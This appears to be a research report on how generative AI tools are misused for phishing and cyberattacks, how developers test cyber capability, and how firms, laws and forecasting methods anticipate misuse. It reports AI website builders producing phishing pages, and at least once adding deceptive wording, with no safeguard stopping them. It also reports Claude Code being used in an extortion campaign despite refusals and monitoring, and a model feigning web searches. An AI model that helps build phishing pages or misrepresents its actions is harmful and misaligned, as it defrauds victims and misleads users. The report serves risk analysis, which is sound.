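Making a phishing page is much simpler than breaking into a network. Lovable, a website builder, turns a written description into a working site and hosts it. In 2025, anyone could use it free for up to five prompts a day. The security company Proofpoint reported in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in emails every month since February 2025. One campaign in February sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

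Proofpoint's researchers tested the builder themselves and got complete phishing sites with one or two prompts. No safeguard stopped them, and the tool added deceptive wording of its own. The free plan also helped abusers, because sites made on it were public and anyone could adapt them. One project imitated the delivery company UPS and collected card details. With a single prompt, another user could have changed the branding and where the site sent the stolen data.

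Lovable removed a group of hundreds of phishing sites in the week that Proofpoint reported its findings. In July 2025 it introduced checks on users' prompts and daily scans of published sites. The security firm Guardio had publicly described the problem in April.

Criminals used v0, a similar tool from Vercel, to copy sign-in pages. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) reports that one of the copied pages belonged to a customer of Okta, which provides sign-in systems. Okta had no evidence that the pages had captured anyone's password. Vercel blocked access to the sites that Okta had identified and worked with it on ways to report others. Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025) quotes Vercel's security chief, Ty Sbano, as saying, "like any powerful tool, v0 can be misused". Okta also found public copies of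 v0, which Vercel's restrictions would not affect.

Free hosting may have helped abusers as much as AI did, because a respectable company's web address makes any phishing page look safer, whether or not AI wrote it. In several of Proofpoint's cases, the Lovable page displayed only a simple puzzle and then sent visitors to a phishing page elsewhere. Trend Micro, another security company, counted these fake puzzle pages and found 52 on Vercel's hosting service, 43 on Lovable's and 3 on Netlify's. Vercel and Netlify also host sites made without AI, so the count doesn't show how many of the pages were AI-generated.

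Authorisation matters here too, since a company may hire a designer to rebuild its own sign-in page. But website builders can check authorisation more easily than coding agents can. Before publishing a page with a well-known logo and a password box, a builder could ask the customer to prove control of that company's web address. Website owners already do this for other online services.

### What developers had tested

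Developers' policies prohibited cyber misuse before these cases. OpenAI's usage policies have listed malware among prohibited uses since 2023, the year criminals began advertising their own chatbots. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited using Claude for phishing, malware and unauthorised access to critical systems such as healthcare databases. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a more detailed section on attacks against computers and networks, citing the new risks from agents.

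A common cyber test in developers' system cards is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, used 50 such challenges from the testing company Irregular and rated the model's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded". The report argues that the challenges are a good proxy for help with real attacks because the model must complete them alone from start to finish. But solving them is different from choosing a victim, searching an unfamiliar network and making money from what is there.

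A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete many steps in sequence, which makes it closer to a whole operation. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes one with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart used it in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

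The agencies also ran ExploitBench, which measures whether the model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. It also reports that, on the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, whereas the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the best of them finished six or seven times.

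One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. Ranges therefore reveal a risk that a score on isolated tasks can hide. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the results do not show how far a customer would have got with the commercial products.

Anthropic had tested more than isolated skills before the extortion case. Its system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025 with the general release of Claude Code, covered capture-the-flag exercises and attacks on simulated networks, and reported how often the models refused malicious coding requests. OpenAI's system card for its coding agent Codex, published the same month, discussed refusals to write malware.

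There is no public record of a test that combined these parts. A tester could have opened an ordinary account, falsely claimed authorisation and used Claude Code against a simulated network while Anthropic's monitoring was running. The useful result would have been the number of machines reached before Anthropic closed the account. In the extortion case, the criminal may have reached 17 organisations or more.

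### Whether developers can remove the harmful part

Safeguards would matter less if developers could remove hacking skills from a model and leave programming skills intact. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

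Moonshot also trained a version of the model without removing the cyber data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained with the cyber data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training therefore added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the cyber data reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth.

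The test may understate the effect, because the model had three attempts at each task, as Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a single attempt would succeed with probability

$$x = 1 - (1 - s)^{1/3}$$

where *s* is the published score. The success rate per attempt would then have fallen from about 54% to 43%. That is a somewhat larger reduction, but still a modest one.

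The result also doesn't show what would happen if a developer left out such material from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept what K3 had already learned about security. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks.

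An outside test supports the view that the model remained highly capable after the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December by the British institute AISI, compared the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. They performed about equally well, although neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot may have kept its promise not to advance the frontier, since Mythos 5 dates from June, but it still gave everyone abilities close to those of a model that Anthropic had restricted.

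Removing data may work better in other fields. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, cites evidence that filtering out material on biological threats can remain effective even when somebody later tries hard to train the knowledge back in. This may be because dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts, which a developer can identify and leave out. Much of hacking consists of reading code, noticing mistakes and testing their consequences, which a model also needs to do to program well.

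### The four checks applied to Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May. By then, the company had described a novice who used Claude to develop malware in its March 2025 threat report, so it had a warning from its own service.

| Check | Record before general release on 22 May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named the misuse? | Policy against phishing, malware and access to critical systems; a system card section on malicious use of coding agents | Yes |
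| Tested for it? | Isolated exercises, simulated networks and malicious requests; no published test of a whole operation through the product under a false claim of authorisation | Partly |
| Working safeguard? | Refusals, monitoring and account bans, which did not prevent the extortion campaign that summer | Partly |
| Changed the release? | A three-month preview, presented as a way to learn how programmers used the product | No public record of a change because of cyber risk |

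Anthropic's safety framework at the time had no formal threshold for cyber ability, so no score on the cyber tests would automatically have delayed the release.

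## What developers wrote about risk, compared with what happened

Anthropic and MyHeritage had named the main misuse of their products before launch, and ElevenLabs probably had too. But searching backwards from a scandal usually turns up some warning. A fairer test is to collect as many warnings as possible first, then count how many of the later harms they cover. Researchers have done this for two large sets of documents, and two older forecasts allow a smaller check.

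### Two early forecasts

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers, some of them at OpenAI, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

| What they thought possible in 2018 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software writes phishing messages tailored to each victim | Came true, at less than a cent per message by 2023 |
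| People use imitated voices to pose as others | Came true, for example in the Biden robocall |
| A swindler eventually appears as somebody else in a video chat | Came true in romance fraud |
| Software picks victims by their wealth and willingness to pay | Partly true: an extortionist used Claude to decide how much to demand |
| Realistic fake recordings of politicians | Came true |
| Attackers use drone swarms, self-driving cars or service robots | Mostly not, outside wars |

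This is a good record, especially on fraud. But this way of scoring the forecast is generous, because the researchers mostly gave no probabilities, and a statement that something may happen is hard to prove wrong. Some of the predictions also came true late. The Hong Kong romance fraud and the extortion campaign with Claude Code happened after the five years ended in early 2023.

The most serious omission from the researchers' list of threats is fake sexual pictures of private people, although Reddit users had already been posting face-swapped pornography for a few months. One possible reason is that the list was divided into digital, physical and political security. A fake nude that a teenager makes of a classmate doesn't fit under any of those headings.

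*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, makes a similar comparison between the company's fears and its records. Its first author was Brundage, who had since joined OpenAI. The company had built its rules and monitoring mainly around misleading political content from its language model GPT-3 and malware from its coding model Codex. Similar worries about automated propaganda had led it to hold back an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019. By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes much more varied than propaganda, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It admitted that it had not anticipated some of this misuse, and that it had anticipated other kinds but not how common they would be.

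OpenAI could only count the misuse it detected, and careful propaganda is harder to detect than ads for miracle pills. Its original fears also look more justified now than they did in 2022, since criminals have used coding models to develop malware. The company correctly predicted what people could do with its models but misjudged which misuses would come first and be most common. That mistake is serious for a company with a small safety team, which has to decide what to monitor at launch.

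### Model cards

Many developers publish a *model card* with each model, a short document describing what the model is for, how well it works and what could go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as of July 2024. Of these, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, and only 2,672 had one that was not an exact copy of another.

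Most of the risk sections were empty. In 52,983 of them, the developer had not replaced the website's template prompt to describe the risks. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen slightly since October 2022, when it was 17% of a much smaller number of cards. Rao and colleagues suspect that it fell because more developers now adapt somebody else's model and reuse its card.

The team used a language model to extract each risk from the remaining text and sort it into one of seven categories. They did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports. They took researchers' views from an MIT repository of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks.

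Malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, 17% of those in the MIT repository and 22% of the recorded incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of incidents. Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together accounted for about half of the incidents. These problems were real, but developers paid little attention to people who would use a working model to harm others.

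The developers who did mention misuse were often vague. The card for one text-to-video model lists as a risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is also the model's selling point. Realistic faces could be used for a romance scam, a fake video of a politician or a false news report, but the description is too general for an engineer to know what to test or block.

The gap between 4% and 22% is weak evidence of poor foresight, because a percentage of mentions measures how much emphasis a risk received, not whether anyone foresaw it. If a developer lists ten risks and one of them is voice fraud, fraud makes up only 10% of the list, even though the developer has named it clearly. The developer would not have been wrong even if fraud then caused every incident involving that model.

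The cards and the incidents also come from different populations. Hugging Face holds hundreds of thousands of models, many of them minor variants or specialised tools that would be of no use for fraud. The incidents that reach the news often involve a few popular commercial services, whose developers may describe the risks on their own websites or in internal documents, which Rao and colleagues did not examine.

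Copied cards probably didn't determine the result. The comparison counts all 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats from a few popular cards that thousands of people copied, but malicious use also makes up 4% of the list without duplicates. The copying does show that only a small minority of developers wrote about risk independently.

The incident figure is no more reliable, because counts based on news reports are biased by which cases journalists hear about. They seldom hear about applicants who don't know that a biased program rejected them, which may make deliberate abuse look more common than it is. But they also miss the many fraud victims who tell nobody.

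### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its significant risks in its annual reports, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so it has more reason to be careful than someone filling in a model card. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies linked to AI incidents, and sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

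In 950 of these incidents (50%), the type of harm appeared neither in the company's reports in force when the incident began nor in its next report. In another 5%, the company added it only afterwards. For fraud, scams and manipulation, companies never disclosed the type of harm in 42% of incidents.

Filings from before the incident matter most for judging whether companies anticipated fraud, and the record in those filings is worse. About 56% of fraud incidents began before the company had mentioned that type of risk. The company disclosed the risk later in a quarter of these cases, and the other three quarters make up the 42% with no disclosure before or after.

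These omissions don't necessarily break any rule. US law requires a company to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If a pensioner loses her savings to a fake celebrity in a Facebook advertisement, Meta's shareholders may never notice. US law also largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for two thirds of incidents in which an AI system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of broad harms to society, such as disinformation. A filing is therefore better evidence of which risks a company thought might cost it money than of which harms it thought might happen.

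The researchers acknowledge that their method favors the companies. They count a filing as a disclosure if it mentions the right type of harm, even if it doesn't name a product or describe how the harm could occur. Two coders checked 94 matches and accepted 89, but almost half of those 89 relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

A company that mentioned 12 of the 24 risk types at random would, on average, have "disclosed" half of its later incidents without foreseeing any of them. To estimate how much of the agreement was due to chance, the team shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, repeating this a thousand times. By chance, 54% of system failures would have had a prior disclosure, compared with the actual 62%. For harms to society, chance would have given 29%, compared with the actual 1%. Companies thus did only slightly better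 than chance at naming their own technical failures, and almost entirely left out harms to society.

The study's most encouraging result is that the share of incidents whose type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents of disclosed types rose from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70, while the number of incidents of undisclosed types barely changed, at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter.

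The share of large American companies that named AI as a significant risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm, or they may have begun to mention more kinds of it. Computer security offers a discouraging precedent. Earlier research found that companies that warned of cyberattacks were more likely to suffer them later, but the link weakened after 2011, when official guidance led companies to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed. Companies' disclosures also seldom showed that they had learned from incidents. Among companies that disclosed the relevant risk both before and after an incident, 45% left the passage unchanged, and another 44% changed it without adding anything about that type of risk.

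Most of the developers discussed so far are missing from this study because they were not listed on a US stock exchange. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic and X were also linked to many. Of the 9,001 recorded incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files such reports. The study therefore shows how large listed companies wrote about AI, but it can't show whether a start-up like ElevenLabs foresaw any misuse of its products.

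### Legal duties to assess misuse in advance

Model cards are voluntary, and securities filings are meant to protect investors. Some European and British laws, however, require a company to consider harm to the public before it changes a product.

| Law | Who must assess | When | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Every year, and before launching functions likely to have a "critical impact" on risk | Smaller services, including most voice cloners and website builders |
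| UK Online Safety Act, section 9 | Services on which users can encounter each other's content | At the start, and before any significant change | Private use of a chatbot or editor, in most cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Before sale and throughout the system's life | Most ordinary consumer features |

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers risks from both a service's design and "the use made of" it, so a company cannot ignore abuse just because its product works as intended. But the company is the first to judge which functions are critical, and it may prefer to decide that none are.

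The British threshold is lower. Section 9 of the Online Safety Act, in the part covering regulated user-to-user and search services, requires a new assessment before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The company has to consider which functions make crime easier and how people use the service. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) explains that this includes unintended uses. Its signs of a significant change include new functions and anything that affects the ability or incentives of "bad actors" to commit offences. On a large service, even a fairly minor change is likely to count as significant.

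Ofcom has already used this duty to make Snap, the owner of Snapchat, rewrite its risk assessment. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* says the regulator felt the original did not accurately represent the risks on the service. Snap submitted a new version on 1 December 2025, and Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* records a "significant and meaningful change" in how the company assessed those risks. There is no public measurement of whether the new assessment made Snapchat's users safer.

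The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing whether a developer could have predicted abuse. It requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. This is broader than this report's definition of misuse because it includes honest mistakes, such as relying on a program for a decision it was never meant to make. The test is what a sensible provider could have foreseen, so failing to consider a misuse is no excuse. But the duty applies to areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and would not normally cover a photo editor or an audiobook studio.

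An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in the first week of December 2026, so the EU no longer relies on developers to foresee that kind of abuse.

### The Grok investigations

The surge of sexualised images on X in January 2026 was the first large test of whether these duties apply to a new AI feature. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, followed on 26 January. Neither had reached a decision by early December.

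The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers X's handling of risk as well as the images. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions and whether it sent a special risk report before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the failures, if proven, would breach the Act's articles on assessing, reducing and reporting risk.

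*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, which suggests that X did not assess it. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", but also called it a "highly adversarial area". Its discussion of protecting minors was mostly about checking users' ages, which does not protect children when someone else posts their pictures.

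Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and that X therefore had to include it in the assessment. Her article is an opinion piece based on her own forthcoming study, and X may dispute the legal point. X could also have covered Grok in a separate report sent privately to the Commission, even though its annual reports don't mention it. The investigation should settle whether such a report exists. If it doesn't, X will have failed the first of the four checks in a more basic way than ElevenLabs did, because X will have left Grok out of the assessment, while ElevenLabs described the danger and then launched without a strong safeguard.

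Ofcom's current guidance would normally rate a service like X as high risk for images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom advises this rating for any service that lets people generate or share pictures and has many of the listed risk factors, such as child users, direct messages and livestreaming. Strong safeguards can justify a lower rating, but Ofcom would generally expect them to include a review of all images. This version of the guidance dates from June 2026, after X launched the edit button. However, the British duty to assess significant changes had already been in force for nine months when X launched the button.

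Ofcom has narrowed its own case, which was still open when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, a problem it considered unrelated to the reports about Grok. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to harmful content, without making any findings on it. It is now concentrating on illegal content, including whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and has promised another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom provisionally decides that X broke the law, X can respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

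The investigation also revealed a gap in British law. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with each other on the service, if they come from a search of the internet, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider has to check users' ages. The Act therefore required xAI to assess the risk of abuse in advance for the feature in X's public feed, but not for the separate app and website, where researchers found the most explicit material.

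Outsiders can't yet read most of these assessments. The Online Safety Act requires only certain large services to publish a summary, and as of June 2026 Ofcom had not yet published the register of those services.

### Naming a harm and predicting what a feature will do

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements that users in the EU had seen billions of times on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, which remained largely unchanged over the first four annual reports, but had not sufficiently assessed the tactics that scammers used repeatedly. These included AI-generated celebrities who appeared to have grown rich from an investment.

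Meta can still contest these findings, and Ofcom opened a separate case in October over the company's British risk assessments. If the findings stand, Meta passed the weakest version of the naming check four years in a row. A study that matched risks by type would count every one of those advertisements as disclosed.

A developer predicting how a feature will be misused has to specify who will use it, against whom, and through which part of the product, as well as the type of harm, such as fraud. Before X added its edit button, for example, someone could have predicted that strangers would use it on women's photographs within days, mostly in replies to the women's own posts. That prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. Unlike a general warning about "risk of non-consensual imagery," it also suggests a test (trying the button on other people's pictures) and a safeguard (limiting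 edits to the account that posted the picture).

Specific predictions fail more often than general ones, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. A company that prepares only for the abuse it has described in detail will be surprised by other kinds, which is a reason to keep a general list of risks as well. But the list can't replace specific predictions, because engineers can only test and restrict particular functions.

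The regulator Ofcom also says in its guidance that it is hard to predict which services people who sexually abuse children will target. It therefore tells companies to judge the risk partly from what a service lets users do, even if no abuse has come to light. Most of the functions it counts as risks for abuse images, such as group messaging and livestreaming, are ways for users to reach each other, and the list does not include an edit button beside a stranger's photograph.

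## Methods for predicting how a new feature will be misused

To predict a particular abuse, a developer can imagine it, look for a similar product that people have already abused, or measure how a model responds to realistic requests. Researchers have built tools for each approach. The tools need different information from the developer, and researchers have checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

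| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured imagination | A description of the product | A list of possible harms and victims | Whether people list more harms |
| Comparison with past incidents | A description of the product and a database of incidents | A ranked list of similar incidents | Whether a language model finds the incidents relevant |
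| Measurement | A finished model and a large set of requests | An estimate of how often the model gives harmful answers | Whether the estimate matches later use or a larger test |

### Structured imagination

Many people who build AI applications don't think about harm while they work. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts for language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms when writing a prompt. Tools for structured imagination try to help by splitting the vague question of what could go wrong into smaller ones.

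*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool that starts from a short account of a system, such as software that screens job applicants. GPT-3 lists people the system might affect, including applicants' families. The tool then pairs each of them with each of several errors, such as rejecting a qualified applicant. It turns each pair into a short story that breaks off at the words "you may be harmed because", and paid online workers and GPT-3 complete the story.

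The researchers tried this on five systems, with 98 workers, and collected 4,113 answers. Only 7% were nonsensical or did not describe a harm. The workers and GPT-3 together also named more types of harm than either did alone. For software that looks for toxic language in employees' messages, the combined answers included about 19 types of harm per affected group, compared with about 14 from either source.

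The method is poorly suited to predicting misuse because it starts from errors, and a voice cloner makes no error when it copies a stranger's voice for a fraudster. In pilot tests, when a story did not explain how anyone would use the system's output, both the workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses of the system, so the researchers added wording to prevent this. That made sense for a study of errors, but a developer worried about misuse might have learned more from the descriptions of problematic uses.

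*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on 774 cases, and explicitly excludes deliberate abuse such as deepfake pornography and identity theft. The method is for finding tasks that need a better model than anyone can realistically build. Deepfake pornography, by contrast, is a problem because models are good enough to produce it.

Farsight runs beside the window where someone is writing a prompt and shows news reports of AI incidents whose text resembles the prompt. A language model also suggests intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, along with the people each might harm, and the user can edit these suggestions.

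Wang and colleagues tested Farsight by randomly assigning 42 people, 14 each, to use Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide. Everyone first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then used their assigned tool on a program that detects toxic text, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, the Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, the Farsight Lite group listed 3.00 more, and the written guide group listed 0.14 fewer. Both versions of Farsight also did more than the guide to make people think about scammers and hackers.

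The comparison with the guide makes it fairly likely that the tool caused the longer lists, but a longer list is not necessarily a better prediction. Seven specialists, who did not know which tool each person had used, rated how likely and how severe the harms were, and the average ratings did not change significantly. The specialists also hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Nobody could check the lists against real harm, because the applications were exercises.

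Newer tools have similar limits. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* found that people who engaged with fictional stories about users named a broader range of harms, spread more evenly over 17 types. This again measures breadth. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that proposes one risk at a time and includes "Malicious Uses" among its six categories. Its prompt instructs the language model to detail how the harm would happen and to avoid phrases like "Creates bias in the system", which are as vague as the risks in many model cards.

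Even a specific prediction is of limited use without a probability. A team with three engineers and a list of two hundred plausible harms still has to decide which to work on first. Some of the nine specialists whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed about AHA! thought the tool might replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

### Comparison with past incidents

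A past incident is at least evidence that somebody found an abuse worth committing, but it is hard to decide which of several thousand incidents matter for a new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) trains a program to rank them. It uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

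GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each description and assigned the product or incident one value for each of eight features, such as its technology and its users. RiskLens then scores every pairing of a product with an incident:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i m_i + \beta_{\text{text}}\, s + b\right)$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the product and the incident share feature *i* and 0 if they don't, and *β<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that feature. *s* measures how similar the two descriptions are, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs on six criteria, including relevance and exploitability, and then found the weights by training the program to reproduce the ratings for 40,000 of those pairs.

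The table compares a hypothetical new phone app, which lets the public retouch portraits by typing instructions, with two invented incidents. In one, people used an image generator on a social network to undress women in photographs. In the other, a portrait app with touch controls lightened the skin of dark-skinned customers who wanted a professional headshot. The weights come from Tang and colleagues, but the matches and the text similarities (0.4 and 0.6) are invented.

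| Feature | Weight | Undressing on a social network | Skin lightening in a portrait app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | 1.178 | 1.178 |
| Application domain | 1.058 | 0 | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 0 | 0.940 |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 0 | 0.859 |
| Output type | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Target users | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
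| Interaction method | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0 |
| Text similarity | 0.503 | 0.201 | 0.302 |
| Total before adding *b* | | 3.912 | 6.381 |

Tang and colleagues did not publish *b*, so the final scores are unknown, but *b* is the same for every pair and can't affect the order. The skin-lightening incident therefore ranks above the undressing incident. The developer should know about the skin-lightening incident, but it is a malfunction, and the undressing incident is a much better guide to misuse.

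The undressing incident loses 2.857 points because it happened on a large social network rather than in a photography app. Part of that penalty is reasonable, since a phone app has no public feed where an abuser could humiliate the victim. But an abuser mainly needs an editor that accepts a photo of someone else, and none of the eight features directly records this. RiskLens displays five incidents by default, so malfunctions in a few very similar apps could push the undressing incident off the list.

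The way databases describe incidents may make this worse. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders not to copy the purpose listed in incident databases, because in misuse cases the listed purpose is often the abuser's aim. If a database lists a photo editor's purpose as harassment, a program that looks for other photo editors may miss it. GPT-4o could make the same mistake when it assigns features from an incident's description.

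To evaluate RiskLens, Tang and colleagues compared it with a simpler program that ranks incidents only by the similarity of the descriptions. They took 50 products that were not in RiskLens's training data and paired the two programs' top five recommendations. GPT-4o, which was not told which program had made each recommendation, chose RiskLens's in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). They repeated the test on 150 products from the twenty months after the training data ended, and GPT-4o chose RiskLens's top recommendation for 128 of them (85.3%).

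The later result is encouraging because the mix of products had changed, with the share that GPT-4o classified as autonomous agents rising from 1% to 18%, so the program's advantage didn't depend on one period's mix.

But RiskLens, unlike the simpler program, was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so it had learned to match the judge's preferences. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs and made the same choice as GPT-4o in 43. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's preferences were idiosyncratic, but the researcher and GPT-4o were judging only whether an incident seemed relevant.

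For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. RiskLens's recommendation was clearly more relevant, but the study did not examine whether anybody later used Selzy for phishing, or whether any other predicted incident happened.

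A direct test would be to hide every incident after a certain date, rank the earlier ones for products already on sale, and then check which of those products people abused. The researchers could try this, because their database contains 1,688 incidents that AIAAIC documented after October 2024. But probably few of the Product Hunt products are well known enough to appear in it, and a product with no reported incidents would not necessarily be safe.

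Based on a study with 21 users, Tang and colleagues later added 13 features, including existing safeguards and categories of harm. GPT-4o chose the expanded version in 224 of 245 pairs (91.4%), but the researchers had also changed its judging criteria, so this percentage is not comparable with the earlier one. Matching a new product to incidents by category of harm is also partly circular, because GPT-4o first has to predict what harm the product will cause, which is what the developer wants to find out.

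### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has a method that makes numerical predictions and checks them after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it because ordinary safety tests mostly use difficult or artificial requests. Such tests can find failures but give little indication of how often they will occur. The method has five steps:

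1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a rule for recognising each kind of bad answer, and count how many answers meet it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
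5. After release, apply the same rules to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Some involve misuse, such as helping with crimes or producing prohibited sexual content, while others are faults of the model, such as inventing facts. Most of the tests were retrospective. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers set their forecasts before looking at the results, and they revised those forecasts after its release.

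They first tested whether simulation could predict if a category of prohibited content would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across nine categories and three releases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the usual test. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no bad answers from either model and so predicted no direction.

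The predicted rates were also often close to the actual ones. The category nearest to fraud is "non-violent wrongdoing", which covers answers that help with illegal conduct involving no direct physical violence. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted 12.0 such answers per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4. An estimate based on the usual test was 0.7.

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

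For GPT-5.4, simulation also scored no better on average than a "no change" forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

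OpenAI announced in June, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that it had begun using the method before releases, alongside targeted tests and human testers. It still listed the method among those it used in December, in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

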